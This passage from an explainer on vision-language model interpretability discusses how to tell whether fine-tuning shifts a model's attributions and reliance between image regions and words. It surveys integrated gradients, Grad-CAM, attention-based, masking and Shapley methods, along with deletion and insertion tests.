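# Does fine-tuning change which evidence a vision-language model relies on?

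## What does it mean to say that fine-tuning changed a model's evidence?

A vision-language model takes an image and text and returns a score, a label or text. Developers usually start with a pretrained model, called the base model, and train it further on examples of one task to produce the fine-tuned model. Given a photograph of a desk with a large silver laptop, a small red mug next to it, a lamp and some papers, and the question "What colour is the mug beside the laptop?", both models may well answer "red". Researchers compute attributions to find out which parts of the input each answer relies on. An attribution is a number that estimates how much a word or image region contributed to a chosen output, called the target score, such as the log-probability of the answer "red".

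Researchers often report a pattern like this one. In the base model, the highest attribution scores fall on the laptop, the largest object in the picture, and on the prompt template, which is the fixed wording and special markers that surround every question. In the fine-tuned model, they fall on the mug and on the words "colour" and "mug". The invented figures below illustrate this pattern with attribution shares, which are fractions of the total positive attribution.

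| Evidence | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop region | 35% | 15% | −20 |
| Template words | 30% | 10% | −20 |
| Mug region | 10% | 35% | +25 |
| The words "colour" and "mug" | 10% | 30% | +20 |
| Everything else | 15% | 10% | −5 |

The attribution shift is the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' attributions for the same input and the same target score. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that an explanation of the fine-tuned model alone cannot separate what training added from what the base model already had.

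*Taking a HINT*, by Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, includes a real pair of heatmaps of this kind, both computed for the answer "yes" to the question of whether a skateboard was the right size for a boy. In the base model, which answered "no", only the boy stood out. After further training, both the boy and the skateboard stood out, and the model answered "yes". The training taught the model to match regions that people had marked, so this shift was intended. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) found the reverse pattern when it compared OpenVLA, a model trained for robot control, with the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL. OpenVLA's heatmaps were diffuse and spread into the background, while Qwen2.5-VL's were compact and centered on the named object. OpenVLA does not descend from Qwen2.5-VL, so fine-tuning may explain only part of that difference.

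### Accuracy can rise on the wrong evidence

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data without being the evidence the question asks about. If most mugs in a training set are white, a model that answers "white" to every question about a mug's color will do well on that set without using the image. Selvaraju and colleagues give the example of a model that calls bananas yellow whatever their ripeness. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) traces the problem back to work by Goyal and colleagues, who showed that early models for visual question answering relied more on text than on vision.

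Current models can still answer some visual questions without seeing the image. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reran its tests with the images removed. Scores fell by up to 60 percentage points on some tasks but barely changed on three others, and one model, Gemma4-31B, reached 100% without images on a multiple-choice task whose scenes had a fixed layout. Fine-tuning on data like that would reward a model for ignoring the images.

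Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both accuracy and dependence on the image in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* They fine-tuned eight models on yes/no questions about ordinary photographs, then tested them on images that contradict common sense, where an answer based on the text alone tends to be wrong. They measured dependence with a score that rises when the input pulls the answer towards the one the model would give without the image, and falls when the image overrides that answer. Plain fine-tuning of Qwen3-VL-8B raised accuracy from 60.5% to 66.1%, but it also raised the score from −0.341 to −0.131, which means the model's answers moved back towards the text-only ones. The 2-billion-parameter version behaved the same way. Adding a penalty on the score to the training objective brought the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 72.4%. In the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the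 same penalty moved the score strongly towards the image, from −0.031 to −0.518, but accuracy barely changed, going from 62.6% to 62.2%.

A model's accuracy can improve while it relies more on its text-only answer, and relying more on the image doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. The scale of the score depends on each model's text-only answer, so Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues decline to rank models by it. Fine-tuning can also change the text-only answer, so comparing a single model's scores before and after fine-tuning involves some of the same uncertainty.

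### Dual encoders and generative models

The evidence on attribution shifts comes from two types of model. A dual encoder, of which CLIP is the best known, has one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a vector, and the output is a single similarity score, the product of the two:

$$s = \mathbf{g}(\text{image})^{\top}\,\mathbf{h}(\text{text})$$

Such a model cannot output the word "red". To test it on the mug question, we write candidate captions ("a red mug beside a laptop", "a blue mug beside a laptop") and take the one with the highest score. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, stress that every term in this score multiplies something from the image by something from the text. A word therefore contributes only in combination with image content, and a heatmap over the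 image alone combines the effects of all the words. If the laptop is bright in the heatmap, that may only be because the caption contains the word "laptop".

Generative models produce text. Qwen3-VL, built by Alibaba's Qwen team (Qwen, 2025), has three parts: a vision encoder, a small network called the merger, and a large language model. The encoder turns the image into features for small patches, and the merger compresses each two-by-two block of features into one image token. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, image tokens then enter the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. Generative and CLIP-style models are related, since the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL first went through CLIP-style training.

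Generative models mix information from words and image regions. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the wording of a prompt changes how later layers represent the colour or shape of the object it refers to. Freezing that object's image tokens partway through the network lowered the model's confidence in its answer. A word such as "mug" therefore influences the answer partly through the mug's image tokens, so an attribution that divides credit between the word and those tokens imposes a separation that is not present in the model's computation.

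### Which weights each kind of training can change

Linear probing, the lightest kind of adaptation, trains a linear layer on top of a frozen encoder, so the encoder's features don't change, only their weight in the final score. Attention, the mechanism by which each token draws information from others, also stays the same inside the frozen encoder, and so do heatmaps of it. But a heatmap of attributions computed from the final score can still change, because the new layer weighs the same features differently.

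Full fine-tuning can change every weight, including those that process the image. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) updated all parameters with two training methods, then tested each resulting vision encoder alone on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark. In one configuration the two encoders' scores differed by 1.83 percentage points, so the choice of method had altered the image features.

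Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices, $B$ and $A$, so the layer uses $W + BA$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 65,536 numbers while 16.8 million stay fixed. LoRA adapters can be placed in different parts of a model. In *General Hazard Detection* (2026), they make up 21.3 million of 7.1 billion parameters, with 20 million in the language model and 1.2 million in the vision encoder. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) adapted only the attention matrices of PaliGemma-3B.

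Where the trainable weights are may matter less for accuracy than one would expect. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025) found no significant difference between adapters on the language model alone and adapters on both the language model and the vision encoder. *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025), which used simple perception problems, also got most of its gain from training the language model, and some more from training the vision encoder too. The location matters a good deal for interpreting a heatmap, because if the vision encoder had no trainable weights, a shift towards the mug has to come from how the later parts of the model use unchanged image features.

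Prompt tuning keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a few extra input vectors that replace hand-written template words. These vectors don't correspond to any words in the base model's prompt, so template words can't be compared before and after tuning. *GLAD* (2025) presents LoRA as an alternative to prompt tuning for CLIP-type models.

Reinforcement learning refers to a kind of training signal and does not specify which weights may change. The model produces answers, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. In one common method, GRPO, the model samples several outputs for each input, and training compares each output with the rest of its group. *GRPO-TTA* (2026) uses that signal to tune only the visual encoder. Song and colleagues let every weight change. They train with DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and count it as reinforcement learning.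 *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) examines 11 checkpoints with probes, simple classifiers that read facts out of a model's internal states. Probe accuracy on the vision encoder stayed roughly the same, while the language model's representations changed and attention moved from text tokens to image tokens.

The starting model in these comparisons has usually been trained extensively already. Qwen trains only the merger at first, then all the weights on about two trillion tokens, and then adds supervised fine-tuning, distillation from stronger models and reinforcement learning. The finished model has therefore had a lot of training on visual questions before anyone fine-tunes it on mug questions. If fine-tuning then shifts attribution only slightly, that may mean only that the model had little left to learn.

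### Four claims in one heatmap

The statement that fine-tuning changed a model's evidence can mean any of four things. For the mug they are:

1. The attribution moved. The mug's number rose and the laptop's fell.
2. The model's reliance moved. A change to the mug now changes the output more than it did before.
3. Reliance moved to the right evidence, the parts of the image and the question that settle the answer.
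4. The model uses that evidence correctly. It takes the colour from the mug and answers with it.

Grounding means relying on the image evidence needed to answer the question and using it as the question requires. A heatmap directly shows only the attribution.

A model relies on a piece of evidence to the degree that its output changes when that evidence changes. Attributions estimate this reliance, and the estimate can be wrong. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and plausible if it matches what people would point to. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) observes that an explanation can be one without the other, and calls it dangerous to confuse them. A heatmap centred on the mug is persuasive because it is very plausible. Researchers often measure plausibility by overlap with regions or words that people highlighted, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations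 with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes, but high overlap doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. There is no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, describes measuring it as an open validation problem, with proxies that rest on different assumptions.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that for any classifier, another exists that gives the same outputs on all realistic data but has almost arbitrary explanations. Attributions can therefore differ greatly from what a model relies on. Their simplest example is a loan classifier that gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. A third input, tax paid, starts with no weight and always equals 0.4 times income, so "0.4 × income − tax" is zero for every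 real applicant. A bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the formula without changing any decision. The gradient explanation, which here is just the weights, becomes 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax. Gender now looks negligible beside the other inputs, but changing it still moves the output exactly as much as before.

Anders and colleagues built such models deliberately, whereas ordinary fine-tuning doesn't aim to produce a particular heatmap. But the cause is general, because training data constrain a model only along the directions in which real inputs vary. The model's behavior along other directions can change during training, and many explanation methods respond mainly to those directions. Selvaraju and colleagues found a less contrived case when they trained a model's attention to match regions people had marked. On a test set whose usual answers differ from those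 in training, accuracy was 39.4% with this extra training and 39.5% without it. The layers after the attention step could still base the answer on the question alone.

To show that fine-tuning changed which evidence a model relies on, researchers have to change the evidence and compare how the original and fine-tuned models respond. For example, they could recolour a red mug blue and check whether each model's answer becomes "blue". *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes a test of this kind on counting questions, but in a single model. The experimenters recoloured objects so that the correct count changed, then swapped the altered image's internal representation into the model partway through its response. The swap made answers matching the altered image more common before the model had written down the relevant attribute, but they observed no such increase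 afterwards. Reliance on an image can therefore depend on when it is measured, because a model that has already written "the mug is red" can take the colour from its own sentence.

A fine-tuned model can rely more on the image without relying more on the mug. If the red mugs in the training photographs mostly stood in one office kitchen, the model might respond more strongly to the kitchen tiles. A total for the whole image, such as the share of attention on image tokens, cannot show whether this happened. It is also not always obvious which evidence the model should use. The question names the laptop, and with two mugs on the desk, the model needs the laptop to identify the right one. If it no longer responded to the laptop after fine-tuning, its heatmap would look tidier, but it could pick the wrong mug.

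A model can also depend on the right region and still answer badly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that deeper layers often attend to the correct region even when the answer is wrong. For instance, a model might use the mug region only to detect that a mug is there, and then answer with the usual colour, white. Covering the mug would change the answer, so a test that hides regions would count the model as relying on the mug, even though it would still answer "white" if the mug were repainted in any colour.

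## How are answers traced back to words and image regions?

The simplest way to compute attributions is to use the gradient, which measures how fast the target score $F$ changes when one input value, such as the brightness of a pixel, changes slightly. Multiplying each value by its gradient gives an attribution called gradient × input. This works for a linear model but can give badly wrong attributions for a neural network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with a single input $x$, whose output equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from then on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gets an attribution of zero, even though raising it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. The probability of "red" levels off in a similar way once a model is nearly certain of its answer.

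### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid this problem by collecting gradients along a whole route. The route starts at a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, and ends at the real input $x$. The integrated gradient of input value $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For a photograph, this means fading the picture in from black, taking each pixel's gradient at each stage, averaging those gradients, and multiplying the average by the pixel's total change. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the route from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the total change of 2 gives the correct credit of 1.

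The attributions always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, the integral is approximated by a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of that difference, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise checking the total each time.

Completeness lets us treat attributions as shares of a score, but the shares depend on the baseline. A pixel with the same value in the photograph and the baseline gets zero attribution, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. If the laptop on the desk were black and the baseline a black image, the laptop could not receive any attribution, however much the model relied on it. The baseline also affects the total. With the question held fixed, suppose a model gives "red" a probability of 0.9 for the photograph and 0.1 for a black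 image. The pixel attributions then sum to 0.8. If fine-tuning raises only the black-image probability, to 0.6, they sum to 0.3, and a table of percentages would not show the drop.

For text, the usual baseline replaces every word's embedding (the vector that represents it inside the model) with zeros, an input that no real sentence produces. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words vectors close to zero.

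The straight route is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods using a single route, only the straight line always gives equal credit to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews this proof and later ones, but cautions that each fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the method still rests on assumptions.

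### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM moves the calculation from the pixels to a late layer of the image network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed it for convolutional networks, where each feature map $A^k$ is a coarse grid recording where in the picture one visual feature occurs. The method averages the gradient of the target score over the $Z$ cells of each map, which gives the map a weight $\alpha_k$. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative cells to zero:

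$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The target can be any differentiable output, including the answer to a question about an image. Moeller and colleagues show that integrated gradients reduce to gradient × input with a single step and a baseline of zero. Applying this to a late layer, summing over the features and dropping negative values gives the basic form of Grad-CAM. This shortcut is fast, but it brings back the problem of near-zero gradients where the output is flat, and the cells' values no longer sum to a known quantity.

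The map's resolution depends on the layer used. The last convolutional layers that Selvaraju and colleagues used have grids of 14 × 14 cells, so a small mug might share a cell with the edge of the laptop. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their maps distinguish less well between answers.

Setting negative cells to zero also hides information. Selvaraju and colleagues do it because negative cells probably belong to other objects, and without this step the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen object. But if the laptop lowered the score for "red" in the base model and had no effect after fine-tuning, its cells would be blank in both maps and the attribution shift would be zero.

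Fine-tuning can change a Grad-CAM map even if the model's response to every possible input stays the same, because Grad-CAM uses the contents of an internal layer and training can rearrange the features there. Integrated gradients computed on the input depend only on the function from inputs to outputs, so two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance.

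### Attention weights and their gradients

Most current vision-language models are transformers, whose layers each contain several attention heads. A single head updates token $j$ by

$$o_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji} v_i$$

where $\alpha_{ji}$ is the attention weight on token $i$ and $v_i$ is the vector that token $i$ supplies. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so they look like a ready-made division of credit.

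Attention weights are not attributions. A large weight on a vector close to zero contributes almost nothing. Later layers may not use what a head gathered, or may use it as evidence against the answer. Information also travels by other routes, as Sundararajan and colleagues note, so attention weights show only part of how it reaches the answer. The model also computes the weights before anyone chooses a target score, so the attention map at the position where it is about to answer is the same whether we want to explain "red" or "blue".

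*AnswerMap* (2026) directly checks explanations of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers by greying out the eighth of the image that an explanation ranks highest, then repeating questions the model had answered correctly. On questions about text in images, greying out the region picked by the best attention layer changed 19% of answers, compared with 8% for a random region and 53% for the region picked by the paper's own method. On questions about everyday scenes, the attention maps did no better than random regions.

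Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, bring in the target score by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient. They keep the positive part and average over the heads $h$ of a layer:

$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big], \qquad \nabla A = \frac{\partial F}{\partial A}$$

Suppose one head puts a weight of 0.4 on the mug with a gradient of 2, and another puts 0.6 on the laptop with a gradient of −1. The mug's product is 0.8, and the laptop's is −0.6, which is set to zero because it is negative. Averaging over the two heads gives the mug a score of 0.4 and the laptop a score of 0, even though the laptop had the larger attention weight.

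The layers then have to be combined. Chefer and colleagues start with a relevance matrix $R$ equal to the identity, since each token at first contains only its own information. For a model that puts image and text tokens in one sequence, every layer applies the update

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

so a token's row gains a share of the rows of the tokens it attended to. At the end, the row for the position that produces the answer holds one score per image patch and one per word.

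The order of clipping and averaging affects the result. If one head's product for the mug is +0.8 and another's is −0.8, averaging first gives the mug a score of 0, while clipping negative values to zero first gives it 0.4. The formula leaves out the transformer's other main component, the feed-forward layers, and the scores don't add up to the target score. They are better suited to ranking patches than to measuring what percentage of an answer came from each.

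### Masking methods and Shapley values

Masking methods don't need access to a model's internals. The simplest, occlusion, covers one region and records how far the target score falls. This measures whether the region is necessary given the rest of the image, so it misses evidence that appears twice. If a laptop's lid reflects a mug, covering either the mug or its reflection may change nothing, and both get a score of zero.

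Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover many regions at once. They generate $N$ random masks $M_n$, run the model on each masked image and average the masks, weighted by the resulting scores. The importance of pixel $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} F(I \odot M_n)\,M_n(\lambda)$$

RISE estimates the average score when a given pixel is visible, so a pixel that has no effect gets the overall average, not zero. When the score is a probability, every part of a RISE map is positive, and a large object gets a large share of the attribution just because it covers many pixels. Subtracting the overall average before computing shares avoids this.

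Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, treat the $n$ parts of the input as players who join one at a time. A part's value is the change in the score when it joins, averaged over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[F\big(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}\big) - F\big(P_i^{\pi}\big)\Big]$$

Here $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of parts that come before $i$ in order $\pi$. In the reflection example, whichever of the two red patches appears first raises the score and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit. The values add up to the difference between the scores for the full input and the empty one, as with integrated gradients.

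Integrated gradients and Shapley values can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the whole straight path from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the score rises only once both inputs are present. Sundararajan and colleagues see no objective reason to prefer either answer, but they object to the amount of computation Shapley values require. A 100 × 100 image has 10,000 pixels and therefore 10,000! orders in which to add them. Practical versions group the pixels into regions and rely on sampling.

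Recent methods reduce computation in other ways or combine different kinds of masking. *AnswerMap* cuts the image into $K$ horizontal and $K$ vertical bands, shows the model each band alone, and asks whether the object is in it. Each cell's score is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column. An 8 × 8 map takes 16 runs, compared with 65 for occlusion. Because the model sees each band alone, the map measures whether a region is sufficient, and a reflection of the object elsewhere in the image cannot hide that region's effect. Multiplying the probabilities can highlight the wrong regions when a question involves two objects. If the mug is at the top left and the laptop at the bottom right, and the model answers "yes" for the bands containing either, the map also highlights the other two corners. The model is also answering a different question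 from the one under study, so the map may show where it can recognise a mug rather than what it used to name the colour. The deletion check described above is evidence that the two are related.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, measure sufficiency and necessity together. Their method, EAGLE, splits the picture into $V$ small regions of similar colour and looks for sets $S$ that score highly on

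$$\mathcal{F}(S) = \sum_{t} p(y_t \mid S) + \sum_{t}\big(1 - p(y_t \mid V\setminus S)\big)$$

The first sum is high if the chosen regions alone are enough for the model to produce the answer tokens $y_t$, and the second is high if the model can't produce those tokens from the rest of the image. At each step, the search adds the region that helps most. With 64 regions, this takes 2,080 evaluations. For image captions from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, EAGLE took 436 seconds, compared with 22 for a gradient method, but used less than half as much memory.

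### Scores for pairs of words and image patches

All these methods give one number to each word or region. Since a dual encoder scores only combinations of words and image content, Moeller and colleagues derive a score for every pair. Let $f(a,b) = \mathbf{g}(a)^\top\mathbf{h}(b)$ be the similarity between image $a$ and caption $b$, with a black image $r_a$ and a sequence of padding tokens $r_b$ as the baselines. The derivation starts from

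$$f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b)$$

This removes the caption's similarity to a black image and the photograph's similarity to an empty caption. The last term corrects for subtracting the similarity between the two baselines twice. The remainder is due to the particular photograph and caption together.

Each difference is the integral of a derivative, so the whole expression equals a double integral, with a sum over all image values $i$ and text values $j$:

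$$\sum_{i,j}\int_{r_b}^{b}\!\int_{r_a}^{a}\frac{\partial^2 f(x,y)}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j}\,dx_i\,dy_j$$

Now write $f$ as $\sum_k g_k(x)h_k(y)$, where $k$ runs over the dimensions of the shared vector space. The image encoder $\mathbf{g}$ doesn't depend on the text and the text encoder $\mathbf{h}$ doesn't depend on the image. The double integral therefore splits into a product of two separate ones:

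$$\sum_k \left(\sum_i\int_{r_a}^{a}\frac{\partial g_k(x)}{\partial x_i}\,dx_i\right)\left(\sum_j\int_{r_b}^{b}\frac{\partial h_k(y)}{\partial y_j}\,dy_j\right)$$

Each factor has the same form as integrated gradients. Taking the straight line from baseline to input turns the image integral into $(a - r_a)_i\,J^a_{ki}$, where

$$J^a_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_k\big(r_a + \alpha(a - r_a)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

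is the average gradient along the way. The text integral works the same way. Multiplying the two and summing over $k$ gives the contribution of each pair:

$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i\left(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\,J^b_{kj}\right)(b - r_b)_j$$

The entries of $A$ sum to the starting expression, apart from the error from computing the integrals in a finite number of steps. If the baselines have almost no similarity to anything, the entries also sum approximately to the similarity score. Summing the entries that belong to the same word and patch gives one number for each word-patch pair.

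The invented scores below include information that a heatmap over the image alone leaves out. Both models compare the photograph with a caption that mentions a mug and a laptop.

| | Model A: mug region | Model A: laptop region | Model B: mug region | Model B: laptop region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mug" | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| "laptop" | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Sum over both words | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

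Model A matches each word to the right object, and model B matches each to the wrong one. A first-order heatmap shows only the bottom row, which is the same for both models. Each word's total score over the image is also the same in both models. If B were the base model and A its fine-tuned version, fine-tuning would have corrected a serious error without changing the first-order attributions.

Real CLIP scores also include negative pairs that disappear in such sums. Moeller and colleagues examined images with two different objects, both named in the caption. The score between a word and the object it named was positive in 97.1% of cases, while the score between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6%. They used the same method to compare CLIP models before and after fine-tuning.

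To save computation, Moeller and colleagues calculate these scores on a late hidden layer instead of the pixels and words. By that layer the patches have exchanged information, so a high score for the mug's patch may partly reflect what surrounds the mug. The derivation also requires two encoders that don't influence each other. In a generative model, words and image patches mix inside one network, so the double integral no longer splits.

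### Answers made of several tokens

A generative model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the image $I$, the question $q$ and the tokens already written:

$$p(y \mid I, q) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t})$$

The answer "The mug is red" has at least four target scores. Only the score for "red" concerns the colour, while "The" and "is" follow mostly from grammar. Averaging all the scores would dilute the evidence for the colour.

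*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) computes a heatmap for each answer token and then weights the tokens. It takes the gradient of the token's score with respect to the attention weights. For each head, it compares the largest gradient on an image token with the largest on a text token, and gives the head no weight if the text value is larger. A similar comparison over all heads filters out answer tokens that depend more on text than on the image. On a test set with marked filler words, the two filters raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 9 to 96.

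These filters produce a clean map of where in the image a model found its evidence. But they are poorly suited to testing whether fine-tuning shifted a model's reliance from text to image, because they discard the text-driven heads and rescale each map to run from 0 to 1. A base model that relied mostly on the question and a fine-tuned model that relied mostly on the image could have equally bright maps.

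*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) also builds on gradient-weighted attention, but it keeps filler words such as "is" because they can be decisive for what the model writes next. It produces separate maps for the image and the prompt, and includes these words in both. To make the image map, it combines the heatmaps of all the answer tokens, weighting each by the token's probability times its average relevance to the prompt, divided by the total for all tokens. This creates a different problem for before-and-after comparisons. If fine-tuning only makes the model more confident of one word, that word's heatmap gets more weight, and the combined map shifts even if every individual heatmap stays the same.

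Chen and colleagues use the order in which EAGLE adds image regions to measure how much each token depends on the image. They track the token's probability as regions are added and sum how far it is above its minimum at each step. A token whose probability barely changes gets a low score, which suggests that the model predicted it from language alone. They argue that comparing only the full image with no image can mislead, because the probability may rise as some regions are added and then fall as others are.

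Evidence can also reach the answer through text that the model has already written, so the final "red" may depend on the photograph only indirectly. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this situation called VTRACE. In one example, a police officer's cap was important to the answer, but direct attribution ranked it 164th of 176 image patches. Following the single strongest path through the model's reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to second.

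VTRACE first estimates how much each token $i$ contributes directly to each later token $j$. At every layer it compares the vector that $i$ supplies through attention with the total update that $j$ receives, and keeps the part that points in the same direction. Before the comparison, it subtracts the average vector of all image tokens from each image token, and likewise for text, so that what counts is how a patch differs from other patches. The results form a matrix $\widehat{W}$, scaled so that its largest entry is 1. Multiplying $\widehat{W}$ by itself gives the contributions that pass through one intermediate token, and higher powers give longer paths. The sum over all of them has a closed form:

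$$R = \gamma\widehat{W} + \gamma^2\widehat{W}^2 + \gamma^3\widehat{W}^3 + \dots = (\mathbf{I} - \gamma\widehat{W})^{-1} - \mathbf{I}$$

The series is finite because tokens can only influence later ones. Yuan and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1. If a mug patch contributes 0.1 directly to "red" and 0.5 to the earlier word "mug", and "mug" contributes 0.4 to "red", then the patch's total contribution to "red" is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

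Their other finding concerns the comparison of images with text. When existing methods ranked image patches and words together, the words crowded out the image. In an example where the model correctly counted two dogs, the ten highest-ranked tokens of two earlier methods included no image patch at all, but did include option letters and punctuation. VTRACE therefore rescales the image scores. It replaces the image, the text, or both with padding and records how far the log-probability of the response falls in each case. It then divides the joint effect between image and text with Shapley values:

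$$\phi_{\text{image}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(D_{\text{image}} + D_{\text{both}} - D_{\text{text}}\big)$$

Suppose the drop is 2 without the image, 3 without the text and 6 without either. The image gets 2.5 of the 6 and the text 3.5, so the image's share is 42%. If the unscaled attributions gave the image 10 points and the text 90, VTRACE would multiply every image score by about 6.4 to reach that share. The ranking of the patches stays the same.

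An apparent division of credit such as "30% template words, 35% mug" can therefore depend heavily on the method. In VTRACE, the padding test alone determines the balance between image and text. VTRACE also rescales scores only if the estimated contributions of image and text are both positive, which could distort a comparison of two models. If the image slightly lowered the probability of the response in the base model but raised it after fine-tuning, VTRACE would rescale only the fine-tuned model's scores, and part of the resulting shift in attribution would come from this rule.

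### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers can check a ranking of patches by removing the highest-ranked ones, which should harm the answer most if the ranking is faithful. Petsiuk and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance and plots the target score against the fraction removed. If the map is faithful, the score should fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from an image without detail and restores the pixels in the same order. The score should then rise early, so a larger area is better.

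Yuan and colleagues adapted the tests to generated answers. They fix the model's original response and measure the average probability per token, using a geometric mean:

$$f(X) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})\right)$$

The researchers test VTRACE by blurring image patches, replacing question words with padding, and removing up to 20 groups of tokens in turn. With image and text together, its average insertion area on Qwen3-VL-8B was 0.610. This fell to 0.470 without the indirect paths through earlier text, and to 0.602 without the rescaling that balances image and text. The indirect paths therefore account for far more of the method's advantage than the rescaling does.

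Two features of these tests limit what they can confirm about an attribution shift. Yuan and colleagues never remove the prompt template's tokens, so their results don't check the attribution to template wording. The standard areas also depend only on how a map ranks the tokens. A map that gives the mug 35% and the laptop 15% gets the same result as one that gives them 26% and 25%, provided the full ranking is the same. To check the sizes of the attributions as well, Yuan and colleagues use a variant called MAS, which penalises a mismatch between the fraction of attribution removed and the change in the score.

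Some methods also have a built-in advantage on the insertion and deletion tests. EAGLE ranks regions so that the answer is probable when only the top regions are visible and improbable when they are missing, which is almost exactly what these tests measure. Its good results show that its search works, but they are weaker evidence that its maps are more faithful in general.

The main objection is that masked inputs look unlike anything in the training data. Covering a mug with a grey rectangle removes the mug but also adds a rectangle, which may itself affect the answer. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a picture restored onto a plain background, which a classifier might mistake for a balloon. They used a blurred background for insertion to avoid sharp edges, but a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier could often fill in small blurred areas from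 their surroundings.

Different maps therefore score well on different tests. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that spread-out maps do better on insertion, and it prefers deletion because that test begins with images close to the original. If fine-tuning made a heatmap more compact, a better deletion score might be partly due to the heatmap's shape.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes retraining the model so that masked images are no longer unfamiliar to it. Its procedure, ROAR, removes the supposedly important pixels from both the training and test images, trains a new model and measures its accuracy. But ROAR requires five training runs for each method and each amount of removal, and it tests the new models instead of the original one. Using it to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version would mean replacing both of the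 models being compared.

Models also differ in how much masking affects their predictions. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that, as random parts of small images of everyday objects were removed, a convolutional network changed its predictions much sooner than a vision transformer. Fine-tuning might also change how sensitive a model is to masking. If covering the mug lowers the score more after training, the model may rely more on the mug, or it may have become more sensitive to grey rectangles. Testing both the original and fine-tuned models with random regions of the same size covered helps separate these explanations.

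Another option is to replace the evidence with something realistic. Moeller and colleagues did this by changing one object's name in each caption, for example from "mug" to "bowl". The similarity score fell in 95.2% of their hand-checked pairs, and the attribution between the changed word and the object's region fell equally often. Every altered caption was still an ordinary sentence, so unfamiliar input is a much less likely explanation for the drop.

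## How should a model be compared with its fine-tuned version?

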